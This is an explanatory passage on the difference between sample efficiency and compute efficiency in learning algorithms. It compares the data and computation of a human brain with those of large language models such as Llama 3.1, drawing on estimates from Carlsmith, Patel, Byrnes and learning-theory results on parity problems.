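# Sample efficiency versus compute efficiency in judging brain-like algorithms

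## What is the difference between needing less data and needing less computation?

A learning algorithm is sample-efficient, or data-efficient, if it needs little training data to reach a given level of performance. A sample is one unit of that data, such as an image, a word of text or a single step in a video game. An algorithm is compute-efficient if it needs few arithmetic operations in total to reach a given level of performance. An algorithm can be efficient in one of these ways but not the other.

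The difference comes up most often when someone compares machines with people. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person has heard and read about 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train the leading language models, the systems behind chatbots, on tens to hundreds of trillions. People can easily infer from this gap that the brain runs a much better learning algorithm, and that an AI system built to learn as the brain does would cost far less to train.

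Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco research lab less than a year old, raised $1 billion in October 2026 to train AI with less data and less computing power (Stanciuc, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, 2026). TBPN's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation* (2026), an interview summary from the start of the year, says the lab is betting that current models waste computation because they need half the internet to train. But in the same interview, co-founder Aidan Smith suspected that data-efficient models might be larger than today's and no cheaper to run, since in Smith's view the brain uses more computation on each word than current models do.

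The inference Smith doubts is missing a step. Learning from fewer samples reduces total computation only if the method doesn't use correspondingly more computation on each sample, and a count of the words heard in childhood doesn't measure computation per sample.

### What training consumes

A language model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Loss measures the prediction error on text outside the training set, so lower is better. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

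Engineers count the computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. (FLOP/s, which looks almost the same, is a rate: how many operations a chip performs each second.)

A simple rule connects these quantities. To make a prediction, the network runs a forward pass, in which each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters spends about 2N FLOP per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes a backward pass, which costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N FLOP for each token of training, and for D tokens:

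training computation ≈ 6 × N × D

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the rule against Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should include only the active ones. The rule is good enough for most purposes, but it is less accurate when the training texts are very long.

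### Fewer samples, more work on each

Computation per sample is the total number of training operations divided by the number of distinct samples. It follows at once that

total computation = number of samples × computation per sample

For both brains and machines, total computation is the number of samples multiplied by the average number of operations performed on each. If a new method reaches the same performance as an existing one with s times fewer samples, but performs k times as many operations on each, its total computation is k/s times that of the existing method. The new method therefore saves computation if k is smaller than s and uses more if k is larger.

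Suppose an existing method learns from 10¹³ (ten trillion) samples and uses 10¹² FLOP on each. By the rule above, a model with about 170 billion parameters uses that much per token if it processes every token once. The new method needs a thousand times fewer samples.

| Method | Samples | FLOP per sample | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 10¹³ | 10¹² | 10²⁵ |
| New, with k = 100 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁴ |
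| New, with k = 10,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁶ |

Both versions of the new method are equally sample-efficient. One uses a tenth of the old computation and the other ten times as much. Someone who knew only that the new method learned from a thousand times less data could not tell which of the two it was. (The figures s and k also belong to one chosen level of performance. A method that saves data on the way to a mediocre result may save much less, or more, on the way to a good one.)

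In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, the same algorithm can need less data if it uses more computation. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, trained networks to estimate how much reward an action would bring, mostly in simulated control tasks. Such a program can reuse stored experience, so the experimenters could choose how many times it updated its network for each new step in the simulated world, a number they call the updates-to-data ratio. As they raised this ratio, the program needed fewer steps to reach a given score but more total computation. The number of steps levelled off towards a minimum that no number of updates could get below. In some environments, below a certain ratio, further cuts no longer saved computation.

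Speaking of *the* sample efficiency of an algorithm is a little misleading, because the same algorithm can use more data and less computation, or the reverse, and its users choose the balance that suits their circumstances. A comparison between a child and a language model is between two learners whose circumstances were very different.

Extra computation also doesn't automatically save data. Rybkin and colleagues had to readjust other settings each time they changed the ratio, because raising it carelessly can make a program perform worse. A follow-up study, *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025), treats total computation as proportional to updates per sample, times model size, times samples. A program can therefore spend more computation on each sample by making more updates or by using a larger network. More updates take longer, because each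 one starts from the result of the last. A larger network takes more memory, but much of its arithmetic can run in parallel. Two methods with the same k can thus differ in running time and memory use.

### When is the trade worth making?

Data has a price as well as computation, and a method that wastes one may still be the cheaper choice overall. Rybkin and colleagues express this as a combined budget:

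F = C + δ × D

Here C is computation, D is the number of samples, and δ (delta) is the amount of computation equivalent to one sample. Computation and data could also both be measured in money or hours. A method that uses less data but more computation lowers the combined total when the data it saves, measured in the same unit, exceeds the extra computation.

The more compute-intensive version in the table saves almost 10¹³ samples and uses an extra 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it breaks even when a sample costs as much as 9 × 10¹² FLOP. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, a round number assumed for illustration, the extra computation costs $90 million, and the method pays for itself if tokens cost more than about $9 per million. Text that a program collects from public web pages costs almost nothing, well below that threshold. A specialist who is paid $100 an hour and writes a thousand words in that hour produces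 text at $100,000 per million words, which is far above it. AI companies buy this kind of material. Patel describes an industry, with revenues in the billions of dollars a year, that hires lawyers, consultants and other professionals to write worked examples and marking schemes for models to learn from.

The version with k = 100 needs no such calculation, since it saves on both counts.

Sometimes more data isn't available at any price. Nobody can commission new inscriptions from an extinct civilisation, or more records of an epidemic that is over. Training is then data-constrained, meaning that the stock of distinct data is fixed while computation is plentiful. Suppose only 10¹¹ samples exist. The existing method needs 10¹³ to reach the target, so it will never get there unless it can somehow make up the difference. The new method needs only 10¹⁰, so even the version that uses 10²⁶ FLOP is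 worth having if its owner can afford to run it. The ratio k/s doesn't help here, because no finite amount of computation gets the old method to the target. The methods should instead be compared by the loss each reaches on the data that exists.

The value of each kind of efficiency depends on the binding constraint, meaning the resource whose shortage most limits performance. If computation is binding and data is nearly free, a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency may be worth nothing. If data is binding, the same gain could be worth a great deal, even with a large increase in computation. The founders of Flapping Airplanes expect both to run short. Asher Spector, another of them, predicted that demand for AI would outpace the supply of both chips and data, Stanciuc reports. They also see customers in robotics, scientific discovery and trading who are already short of data, according to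 TBPN. For a robotics company with a small collection of recordings, an algorithm that learned from a thousandth of the data would be valuable regardless of its electricity costs.

### What counts as a sample

The arithmetic so far assumes that everyone agrees on how to count samples, and it is easy to count the wrong thing.

Repetition is the simplest source of confusion between data and computation. In guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of an unnamed language model with 2.6 billion parameters. Its developers had 61 billion tokens and went through them 164 times, so the model processed about 10 trillion tokens in all, using roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. D in the 6 × N × D rule is the 10 trillion, because every pass takes computation, but the model needed only 61 billion tokens of data. It used 164 times as much computation per distinct token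 as a single pass would have. Another model in the same guidelines, with 2.5 billion parameters, processed 12 trillion tokens using 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. If those tokens were all different, the second model used nearly 200 times as much data as the first for about the same computation. The Commission gives no performance figures for either model, so we cannot tell which was the better use of the money.

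In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model of its world and uses it to simulate the results of possible actions. If the program takes 100,000 steps in a real game and follows each with 1,000 simulated ones, it learns from about 100 million steps, only 100,000 of which come from the game. When real steps are scarce, because a robot arm wears out or a trial takes a day, the sample count to report is 100,000. The simulated steps all add to the amount of computation used.

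The same goes for synthetic data, which a model or program produces in place of people. For models that may come under the stricter European rules, the Commission counts the computation used to generate such data if the data is not publicly accessible, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts toward the total. Patel regards much of the reinforcement learning now done on language models as this kind of data generation. The model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task, a checking program picks out the successes, and training makes those more likely. This is one sample if we count the tasks that a person had to write, but it takes the computation of hundreds or thousands of attempts.

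In other cases, the environment is itself software. A chess program can play another game against itself at any time, so it needs only computation to produce new samples. Sample efficiency matters much less in these cases than it would on a hospital ward.

### Training a model and running it

Everything above concerns training. A model in use needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2N FLOP per token, compared with 6N in training. A model trained on D tokens will therefore have used as much compute serving users as it did in training once it has processed 3D tokens for them.

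It therefore matters where a sample-efficient method does its extra work. If it goes over the data more often or trains on more imagined data, the extra computation ends with training. If it relies on a bigger network, as Smith suspects may be necessary, every later use also takes more computation. Suppose that in the table's k = 100 example, which looked favorable, the hundredfold extra work comes entirely from a model with a hundred times more parameters. Training saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but each token in use takes about 3.3 × 10¹³ FLOP more. The extra computation cancels the saving after 270 billion tokens, which is 270 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs, for each of a billion users.

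Patel uses the same accounting to defend sample-inefficient training. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would not be worth training, because one person can work on only one project at a time. But a company can copy a trained model and spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. On this argument, poor sample efficiency does not prevent commercial success as long as enough data is available.

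### Brain-like algorithms

Here, a brain-like algorithm is a learning method modelled on how the brain learns. A program that learned a language from as few words as a child hears would match the child's sample efficiency, but it would be brain-like only if it used a procedure like the brain's. Energy efficiency is a separate measure, because energy use depends on the hardware as well as on the number of operations. Flourish, a startup that Stanciuc mentions alongside Flapping Airplanes, is working on brain-inspired AI that uses less energy.

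AI forecasters argue about brain-like algorithms because the amount of computation they need affects who could build a very capable system, and how soon. If a brain-like method saved both data and computation, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects, a small group with modest equipment might be able to train such a system. But a method that saved data by using more computation would leave the advantage with whoever owned the most chips.

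The difference also matters for regulation. Erben and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and places extra duties on its developer, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The existing method in the table uses that amount. One of the two new versions would fall well below the threshold and the other well above it, though both learn from the same ten billion samples.

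## How do a person's data and computation compare with a language model's?

### Counting words

Researchers estimate how many words a child encounters by recording a sample of families and extrapolating. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses a rate of 13,000 words a day, or 19 million by the age of four. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses an older figure of 30,000 a day. If these rates held until age 12, the totals would be about 57 million and 131 million. BabyLM, a yearly contest in training language models on roughly the amount of text a child might encounter, sets its limit between these totals, at 100 million words (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) kept that limit in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, the call for this year's entries.

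Patel's figure of 200 million words by adulthood, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes about 2,000 words per waking hour, so it corresponds to the higher daily rate. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives a higher figure of 350 million by college age. Exposure also varies between children. American three-year-olds have heard from 10 to 33 million words, according to *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023).

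This uncertainty is small beside the gap with language models. A June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong lists the training sets of several models whose weights anyone can download: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. The smallest of these is about 40,000 times the highest estimate for a young adult. The largest is nearly 500,000 times what someone would have heard by 18 at the lower daily rate. At 30,000 words a day, it would take 1.4 million years to hear as many words as Llama 3.1 had tokens. (Tokens are a little shorter than words. At four characters to a token and five to a word, 15 trillion tokens are about 12 trillion words, which changes little.)

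*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) offers no sign that the talk children hear is unusually good training data for a neural network. The study trained small language models on transcripts from BabyView, a collection of about 1,500 hours of video filmed from young children's point of view. The transcripts used came from 20 English-speaking families and totalled 2.8 million tokens. The best of the models trained on the whole set picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a test of basic world knowledge, such as which of two scenarios is plausible, the models did no better than guessing. Models trained on artificial conversations written by GPT-4 improved faster on meaning and world knowledge as the amount of text grew. The test is a modest one, though, since 2.8 million tokens is only about three months of listening at the higher rate.

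*How poor is the stimulus?* tested models in conditions closer to a child's, training them on 8.5 million words of speech to children, near the low end of what a three-year-old has heard. It then tested how the models turned statements into questions. English speakers turn "the dog that has eaten can sleep" into "can the dog that has eaten sleep?" by moving the main verb's auxiliary. A learner who moved the first auxiliary instead would produce "has the dog that eaten can sleep?". Children between three and five almost never make that kind of mistake, but the models favored questions based on word order, like the second one. The children had therefore learned a rule that these networks had not, from a similar number of words.

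### What the senses add

Children learn from what they see and do as well as from words. A child who hears "dog" is often looking at one and may be chasing it, while a model trained only on text has to infer what a dog is from the words that appear around "dog". Counting words therefore leaves out most of what a child takes in. Researchers disagree about how much it leaves out and whether that matters.

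In a well-known 2024 estimate, which the LessWrong post criticizes, the AI researcher Yann LeCun calculated that a four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data as a large language model. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes per second and by the 16,000 hours a child is awake in the first four years, which gives about 1.15 petabytes (1,150 terabytes) of visual data. A training corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, is 20 terabytes.

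The post's main correction is to LeCun's assumption that each fibre carries 80 bits per second. Live Science reported that researchers measured signals in guinea pig retinas, where about 100,000 output cells sent roughly 875,000 bits per second, or about 9 per cell. A human retina has about a million output cells, so at that rate it would send about 10 million bits per second. Because the two eyes see much the same scene, the post counts the pair as 1.2 eyes' worth of information. This gives about 300 terabytes over 200 million waking seconds, up to age 12.

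For text, the post uses the largest corpus, 40 trillion tokens, and counts 4 bits of information per token because much of any text is predictable from what came before. That makes 20 terabytes, about a fifteenth of the visual total. If each token counted at its storage size of 16 bits, the visual total would be only four times the text total. The 15-fold figure is a slightly fairer comparison, but the visual total still includes a lot of repetition, such as hours of looking at the same kitchen.

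Other researchers' estimates of the flow of visual information vary widely, depending on where along the route they measured it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate that an optic nerve could carry at most about 100 million bits per second. *The restless brain* estimates that a million bits per second leave the retina and 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal. Zheng and Meister also reviewed tasks such as typing, memorising cards and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, and concluded that people take in and act on about 10 bits per second. The table applies each rate to the same 200 million seconds.

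| Where the information is counted | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Compared with 40 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both optic nerves, LeCun | 160 million | 4,000 TB | 200 times more |
| One optic nerve, upper limit, Zheng and Meister | 100 million | 2,500 TB | 125 times more |
| Both retinas, LessWrong post | 12 million | 300 TB | 15 times more |
| Leaving the retina, *The restless brain* | 1 million | 25 TB | about the same |
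| Reaching the visual cortex, *The restless brain* | 10,000 | 0.25 TB | 80 times less |
| Used in behaviour, Zheng and Meister | 10 | 0.25 GB | 80,000 times less |

In the last row, the person's figure is tens of thousands of times smaller than the model's, much as in the word count. Zheng and Meister argue that the senses teach the brain little beyond this. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself. They calculate that even if the kittens had learned perfectly that most edges were within 20 degrees of vertical, the kittens would have gained only about two bits.

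I don't think this settles the question, because a learner can need much more data than it retains. Whether a coin favours heads is one bit of information, but finding out can take thousands of tosses. Similarly, a brain might need a lot of visual data to form a compact understanding of objects and space.

Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through the senses by adulthood, or very roughly 25 to 1,000 tokens per waking second over 18 years. On that count, Llama 3.1 was trained on 150 times as many tokens as a person with 100 billion tokens of experience. The LessWrong post maintains that a child's sensory stream would match or exceed the largest text corpora even in tokens. Both estimates depend on how many tokens a second of sight counts as. That number has no natural value, because engineers can cut the same video into many tokens or few.

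Another reply, which doesn't need the conversion, is that people blind from birth receive no visual data and are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes makes this point in a comment on the post and extends it to people who are both deaf and blind. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully capable general thinkers. If people can lose most of their sensory data without much harm to their general intelligence, the volume of that data can't be what makes them learn quickly.

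The strength of this argument depends on how much of the data is visual. Byrnes thinks more than 99% is, though he gives the figure from memory and calls the calculation controversial. If he is right, a blind child would receive at most about 3 terabytes by age 12, less than the information in the text corpus. But the post guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own body together might double the visual total, in which case a blind child would still receive about half the data. Nobody lacks all the senses, so the argument can't show that a person could learn from words alone. It does make it hard to believe that the raw bandwidth of the eyes closes the gap. Byrnes also points out that a fair comparison would include the images many current models train on in the model's data.

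### Evolution and the genome

Another objection is that a newborn has already had its pretraining. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the human brain, whereas a language model starts from random numbers. On this view, the words a child hears and reads correspond only to a small amount of further training after pretraining.

The genome limits how much information a baby can inherit. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, so it takes two bits to record. That makes 6 billion bits, or just under 0.8 gigabytes, and only part of it relates to the brain. (Patel, who makes the same argument, gives 3 gigabytes, which would be right if each letter took a whole byte.) Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Zheng and Meister estimate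 that recording the strength of each would take some 50 terabytes. The genome is tens of thousands of times too small to hold that, so a baby can't have inherited anything like a trained network's parameters.

A brain could have inherited something short that still spares it a lot of learning. The retina, for example, contains many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and its wiring follows the types, so one genetic change can alter the same circuit in thousands of places. In effect, the genome records once that an edge on the left of the scene is the same kind of thing as an edge on the right, so no part of the retina has to learn this separately. Engineers built the same assumption into convolutional neural networks with a few lines of code that reuse one small set of parameters across a whole image, which greatly reduces the training data needed.

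Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the measures of error or success that learning tries to improve. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions were the more important find. Built-in drives such as curiosity, hunger and interest in other people could direct a child's attention towards what is most worth learning. The LessWrong post offers some evidence from video games: programs rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations eventually beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a well-known Atari set, including some where rewards are rare. This suggests a compact drive can matter, but it doesn't come close to explaining a 75,000-fold difference in the number of words a person and a language model learn from.

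If this is right, the evolution objection explains the data gap but doesn't eliminate it. Anyone who could work out the inherited settings and drives and program them in could reduce the data needed without repeating evolution. The post treats each animal's life as one trial in an enormous search, and predicts that recreating the more intricate drives would take a lot of computation. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), accepts that the brain contains some finely tuned design, but thinks a small team of programmers could work it out by trial and error.

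### What an adult brings to a new task

Many comparisons of a single skill, such as playing a game or driving, set an adult's few hours of practice against a program's entire training, although the adult can also draw on years of earlier experience. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this experience helps by preventing players from using some of it.

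The researchers began with a simple game in which a robot climbs ladders and avoids enemies to reach a princess. Forty people, with no instructions, finished it in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 key presses or similar inputs. When the researchers redrew the same game with unfamiliar textures, another forty people needed two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity took about 4 million inputs on either version. The new textures didn't slow it down because it had no prior knowledge of ladders or princesses to rely on.

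For the main experiment, the team built a larger game with a key to collect and a door to open. They made several versions that differed in appearance or controls but kept the same route to the goal. A new group of 120 people played each version.

| Version | Average minutes to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 |
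| Empty space textured to look like ladders and platforms | 4.7 |
| Objects with misleading pictures, such as ice cream for a danger | 6.1 |
| As with textured space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 |
| Cues to objects, their meaning, their use and their similarity all masked | 20 |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, up from about three, and wandered almost at random. Many people quit before finishing, and the researchers raised the pay in response, so 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty. Turning the whole game on its side or reversing the arrow keys had a milder effect, and players finished in around three minutes.

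Dubey and colleagues tested the program on altered versions of the small game to check whether the changes had simply made the games harder to see. The program did about as well without the cues to meaning, objects and use. It needed nearly twice as many inputs when similar things no longer looked similar, which the team attributed to its convolutional network. That network has the assumption about visual similarity built in, so the program started with one human-like assumption that the altered game violated.

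So a large part of the human advantage at a new game is knowledge from elsewhere, though it isn't clear that all of it is. At the pace of the simple game, 20 minutes of the masked game is roughly 60,000 inputs, still far below 4 million, even though the masked game was too large for the programs of the time to finish. Its players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. The experiment can't show whether those expectations account for the remaining difference or whether people also have a better way of learning from each attempt.

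Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Language models gain from prior knowledge in the same way. The LessWrong post points out that a trained model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, which looks much more like human learning than pretraining does. Patel objects that this advantage runs out quickly in practice, noting that AI companies pay hundreds of experts to supply examples for each new skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

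The argument from prior knowledge is strong against claims about a teenager's 20 hours of driving lessons but much weaker against the word count. That count starts at birth, so it already includes the words from which a person built up that knowledge.

### How much computation the brain does

Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so a brain has no FLOP to count. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) instead estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do what the brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

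The method to which Carlsmith gives most weight adds up the signals between brain cells. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels to other neurons through synapses. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's own summary, sets out the steps:

- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- A neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes pass through synapses each second.
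- Computing the effect of one spike at one synapse takes between 1 and 100 FLOP.

Multiplying the low ends gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ends gives 10¹⁷. This range also covers the computation needed to model whether each neuron fires, at 100 to a million FLOP/s for each of about 10¹¹ neurons. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%.

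The last step is the weakest, because nobody knows how much of a neuron's behaviour matters. If a synapse does little more than add a number to a running total, one operation is enough. But some researchers have needed a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron in detail, and applying their model to the whole brain could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The computation needed for learning is also very uncertain, because neuroscientists don't fully understand how synapses change with experience. Carlsmith guesses that it fits within the same range, partly because many of these changes are slow.

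As a check, Carlsmith scaled up from parts of the brain whose work computers can imitate. Scaling up an old estimate for the retina, which assumed that it only detects edges and motion, gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole brain. Scaling up from newer neural networks that predict the retina's output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as weak evidence, because those networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

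In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues for a lower number, using the low end of the synapse count and one operation per spike. He treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit. He would go lower still, because a program could carry out the brain's method directly without imitating its cells. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers quickly, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them is very slow. Byrnes suggests dividing by something like 100 to account for this, and says that he gives no justification for the figure.

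To get from a rate to a total, we need a length of time. Thirty years is roughly a billion seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s a person reaches full adulthood after

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Ajeya Cotra used this figure in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, as Byrnes recounts in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). Cotra multiplied it by about 1,000 because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts and because AI models already needed much more data than people. Byrnes objects that the first reason counts the same inefficiency twice, since Carlsmith's estimate is already in computer operations and so includes the efficiency lost in moving from cells to chips. I find this persuasive for a program that copies the brain's method. For a program that uses some other method, a figure based on the brain is little evidence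 either way. Cotra gave the estimate built on this figure only 5% of the weight in the forecast.

### Computation per word

By the 6 × N × D rule, Llama 3.1 405B used about 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP on each token of training, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 15 trillion tokens. (The slightly higher total given earlier uses a less rounded token count.) A person who uses 10²⁴ FLOP and encounters 200 million words uses 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word.

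The person therefore meets 75,000 times fewer words than the model, uses about 2,000 times more computation per word, and uses about 36 times less computation in total. In the earlier formula, s is 75,000 and k is about 2,000. On these central figures, the brain is more efficient in both data and computation, but its advantage in computation is far smaller.

That lead may not exist. The next table repeats the sum at both ends of Carlsmith's range.

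| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 30 years | Per word, compared with Llama 3.1 per token | Total, compared with Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 20 times more | 3,600 times less |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 2,000 times more | 36 times less |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 200,000 times more | 2.7 times more |

The two totals are equal if the brain runs at about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is inside the range. Above that rate, the person is less compute-efficient than the model, even though the word counts are the same.

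The number of words doesn't affect the last column, because a person's total computation is a rate multiplied by a time. We use the number of words only to calculate computation per word. If we accept Patel's larger count and give the person 100 billion tokens of sensory experience, the data gap falls from 75,000 to 150 and the person's computation per token falls to about four times Llama's, but their total computation is still 36 times less. The argument about eyes and optic nerves therefore changes our estimate of the brain's sample efficiency, but not of its compute efficiency.

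Several choices in this comparison are debatable. Patel's 200 million words stop at adulthood, while the billion seconds run to about age 30. Counting only to age 18 lowers the person's total to 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP, 64 times less than Llama's. The brain's figure also includes sleep, digestion, walking and everything else the brain does, and it covers using knowledge as well as acquiring it, while Llama's covers only training. These choices all overstate how much computation the brain uses to learn, though leaving out evolution has the opposite effect.

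A more basic difficulty is that efficiency is defined for a given level of performance, and a person and a language model perform differently. Llama 3.1 can write in more languages and recall more facts than any person, while a competent adult can hold down a job for years and learn its peculiarities. The comparison also depends on which model is used. The 2.5-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's guidelines used less than a fifth of the person's computation, on the central figure, and about 60,000 times as much text, but it doesn't match the person's overall ability.

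Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the strongest models are now much larger. Their developers keep most of the details private, so any estimate of their compute is rough. Patel puts current frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters, and a rumoured 10 trillion is plausible for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to the LessWrong post. The estimate here assumes 5 trillion parameters and a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, the largest on the list of open models. If the model uses every parameter to process each token, pretraining takes 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If it uses only a tenth of them, an assumption for illustration, pretraining takes 1.2 × 10²⁶. These totals are about 1,200 and 120 times the central figure for a person, and even the smaller one slightly exceeds the top of Carlsmith's range. Reinforcement learning would add to both.

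Compared with a model of that size, the brain probably uses less computation overall, unless its neurons are much more complicated than Carlsmith supposes. It still uses more computation per word. If we count each synapse as one parameter, which is a loose equivalence, the brain has about 250 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. One popular explanation of why the brain needs so little data is that larger networks need less.

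## How much data can extra computation replace in principle?

Using a larger network is one way to replace data with computation. A learner with unlimited computation could manage with much less data. Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, describes roughly how little it would need.

### Learning with unlimited computation

Suppose a learner sees a string of bits one at a time and has to predict the next one. Solomonoff's method considers every computer program that could be generating the string. It gives a program L bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more. It discards any program whose output contradicts the string. In a simplified version, the learner predicts whichever bit has the greater total weight among the remaining programs.

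Such a learner can't make many mistakes. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start (the programs have to be written in a code that ensures this). When the learner is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight predicted the wrong bit and are discarded, so every mistake at least halves the total. The program that generates the string is never discarded, and its weight is 2⁻ᴸ, so the total can halve at most L times. If the true rule fits into 100 bits, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the string is. This doesn't strictly limit the number of samples needed, because a stretch of uninformative data can postpone the mistakes, but no learner could do much better across all possible rules.

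Nobody can run this method. Some programs run forever without producing another bit, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can reliably identify them. A time limit on each program avoids that problem, but there are still far too many programs to try. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and spending a single FLOP on each would take more than 30,000 times the computation that trained Llama 3.1. Each extra bit in the rule's length doubles the number of candidate programs but adds only a fixed amount to the maximum number of mistakes.

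So in principle computation can replace nearly all data beyond what it takes to identify the rule. The amount of computation required may be absurdly large, and the theory doesn't establish how much of it a cleverer method could avoid.

### A hidden rule about switches

Learning theorists can work out how much data and how much computation a learner needs for one small problem. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes it with a light bulb and n switches. Only k of the switches work, and flipping any one of those always turns the bulb on or off. The learner sees random settings of all the switches and whether the bulb is on, and has to find the k that work. Mathematicians call this a parity rule, because the bulb depends on whether an odd or even number of the working switches are on.

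If 3 of 50 switches matter, there are 19,600 possible sets. Each observation rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so 24 observations leave only the right one about 99.9% of the time. If 10 of 1,000 switches matter, there are 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, but 90 observations are enough. Trying every set is easy in the first case and infeasible in the second, even though the second needs less than four times as much data.

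Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving simultaneous equations by subtracting one from another, is much faster. Each observation gives an equation with 1,000 unknowns, and each unknown is whether a particular switch matters. Solving the equations takes roughly 1,000³ (a billion) steps, and the learner needs about 1,010 observations to be nearly sure that there is only one solution. The learner therefore uses eleven times as much data but over 10¹⁴ times less computation.

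The shortcut fails if the bulb sometimes shows the wrong state, because each subtraction spreads the errors to other equations. The noisy problem still needs only a modest number of observations, but computer scientists believe that the number of steps grows roughly as n raised to some multiple of k, even when errors are rare, which would be little better than trying every set. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that several cryptographic schemes depend on this belief.

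The problem is hard for neural networks even without noise in the bulb. They learn by gradient descent, making many small adjustments that each reduce the error a little. This works best when a partly correct answer is better than a wrong one, but in this problem a guess with nine of the ten switches right predicts the bulb no better than a coin toss.

Edelman and colleagues derive a minimum price for learning this way, assuming a little noise in the adjustments. Apart from logarithmic factors, training can't succeed on every such rule unless

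parameters × updates × samples ÷ chance of success > ½ × number of possible sets

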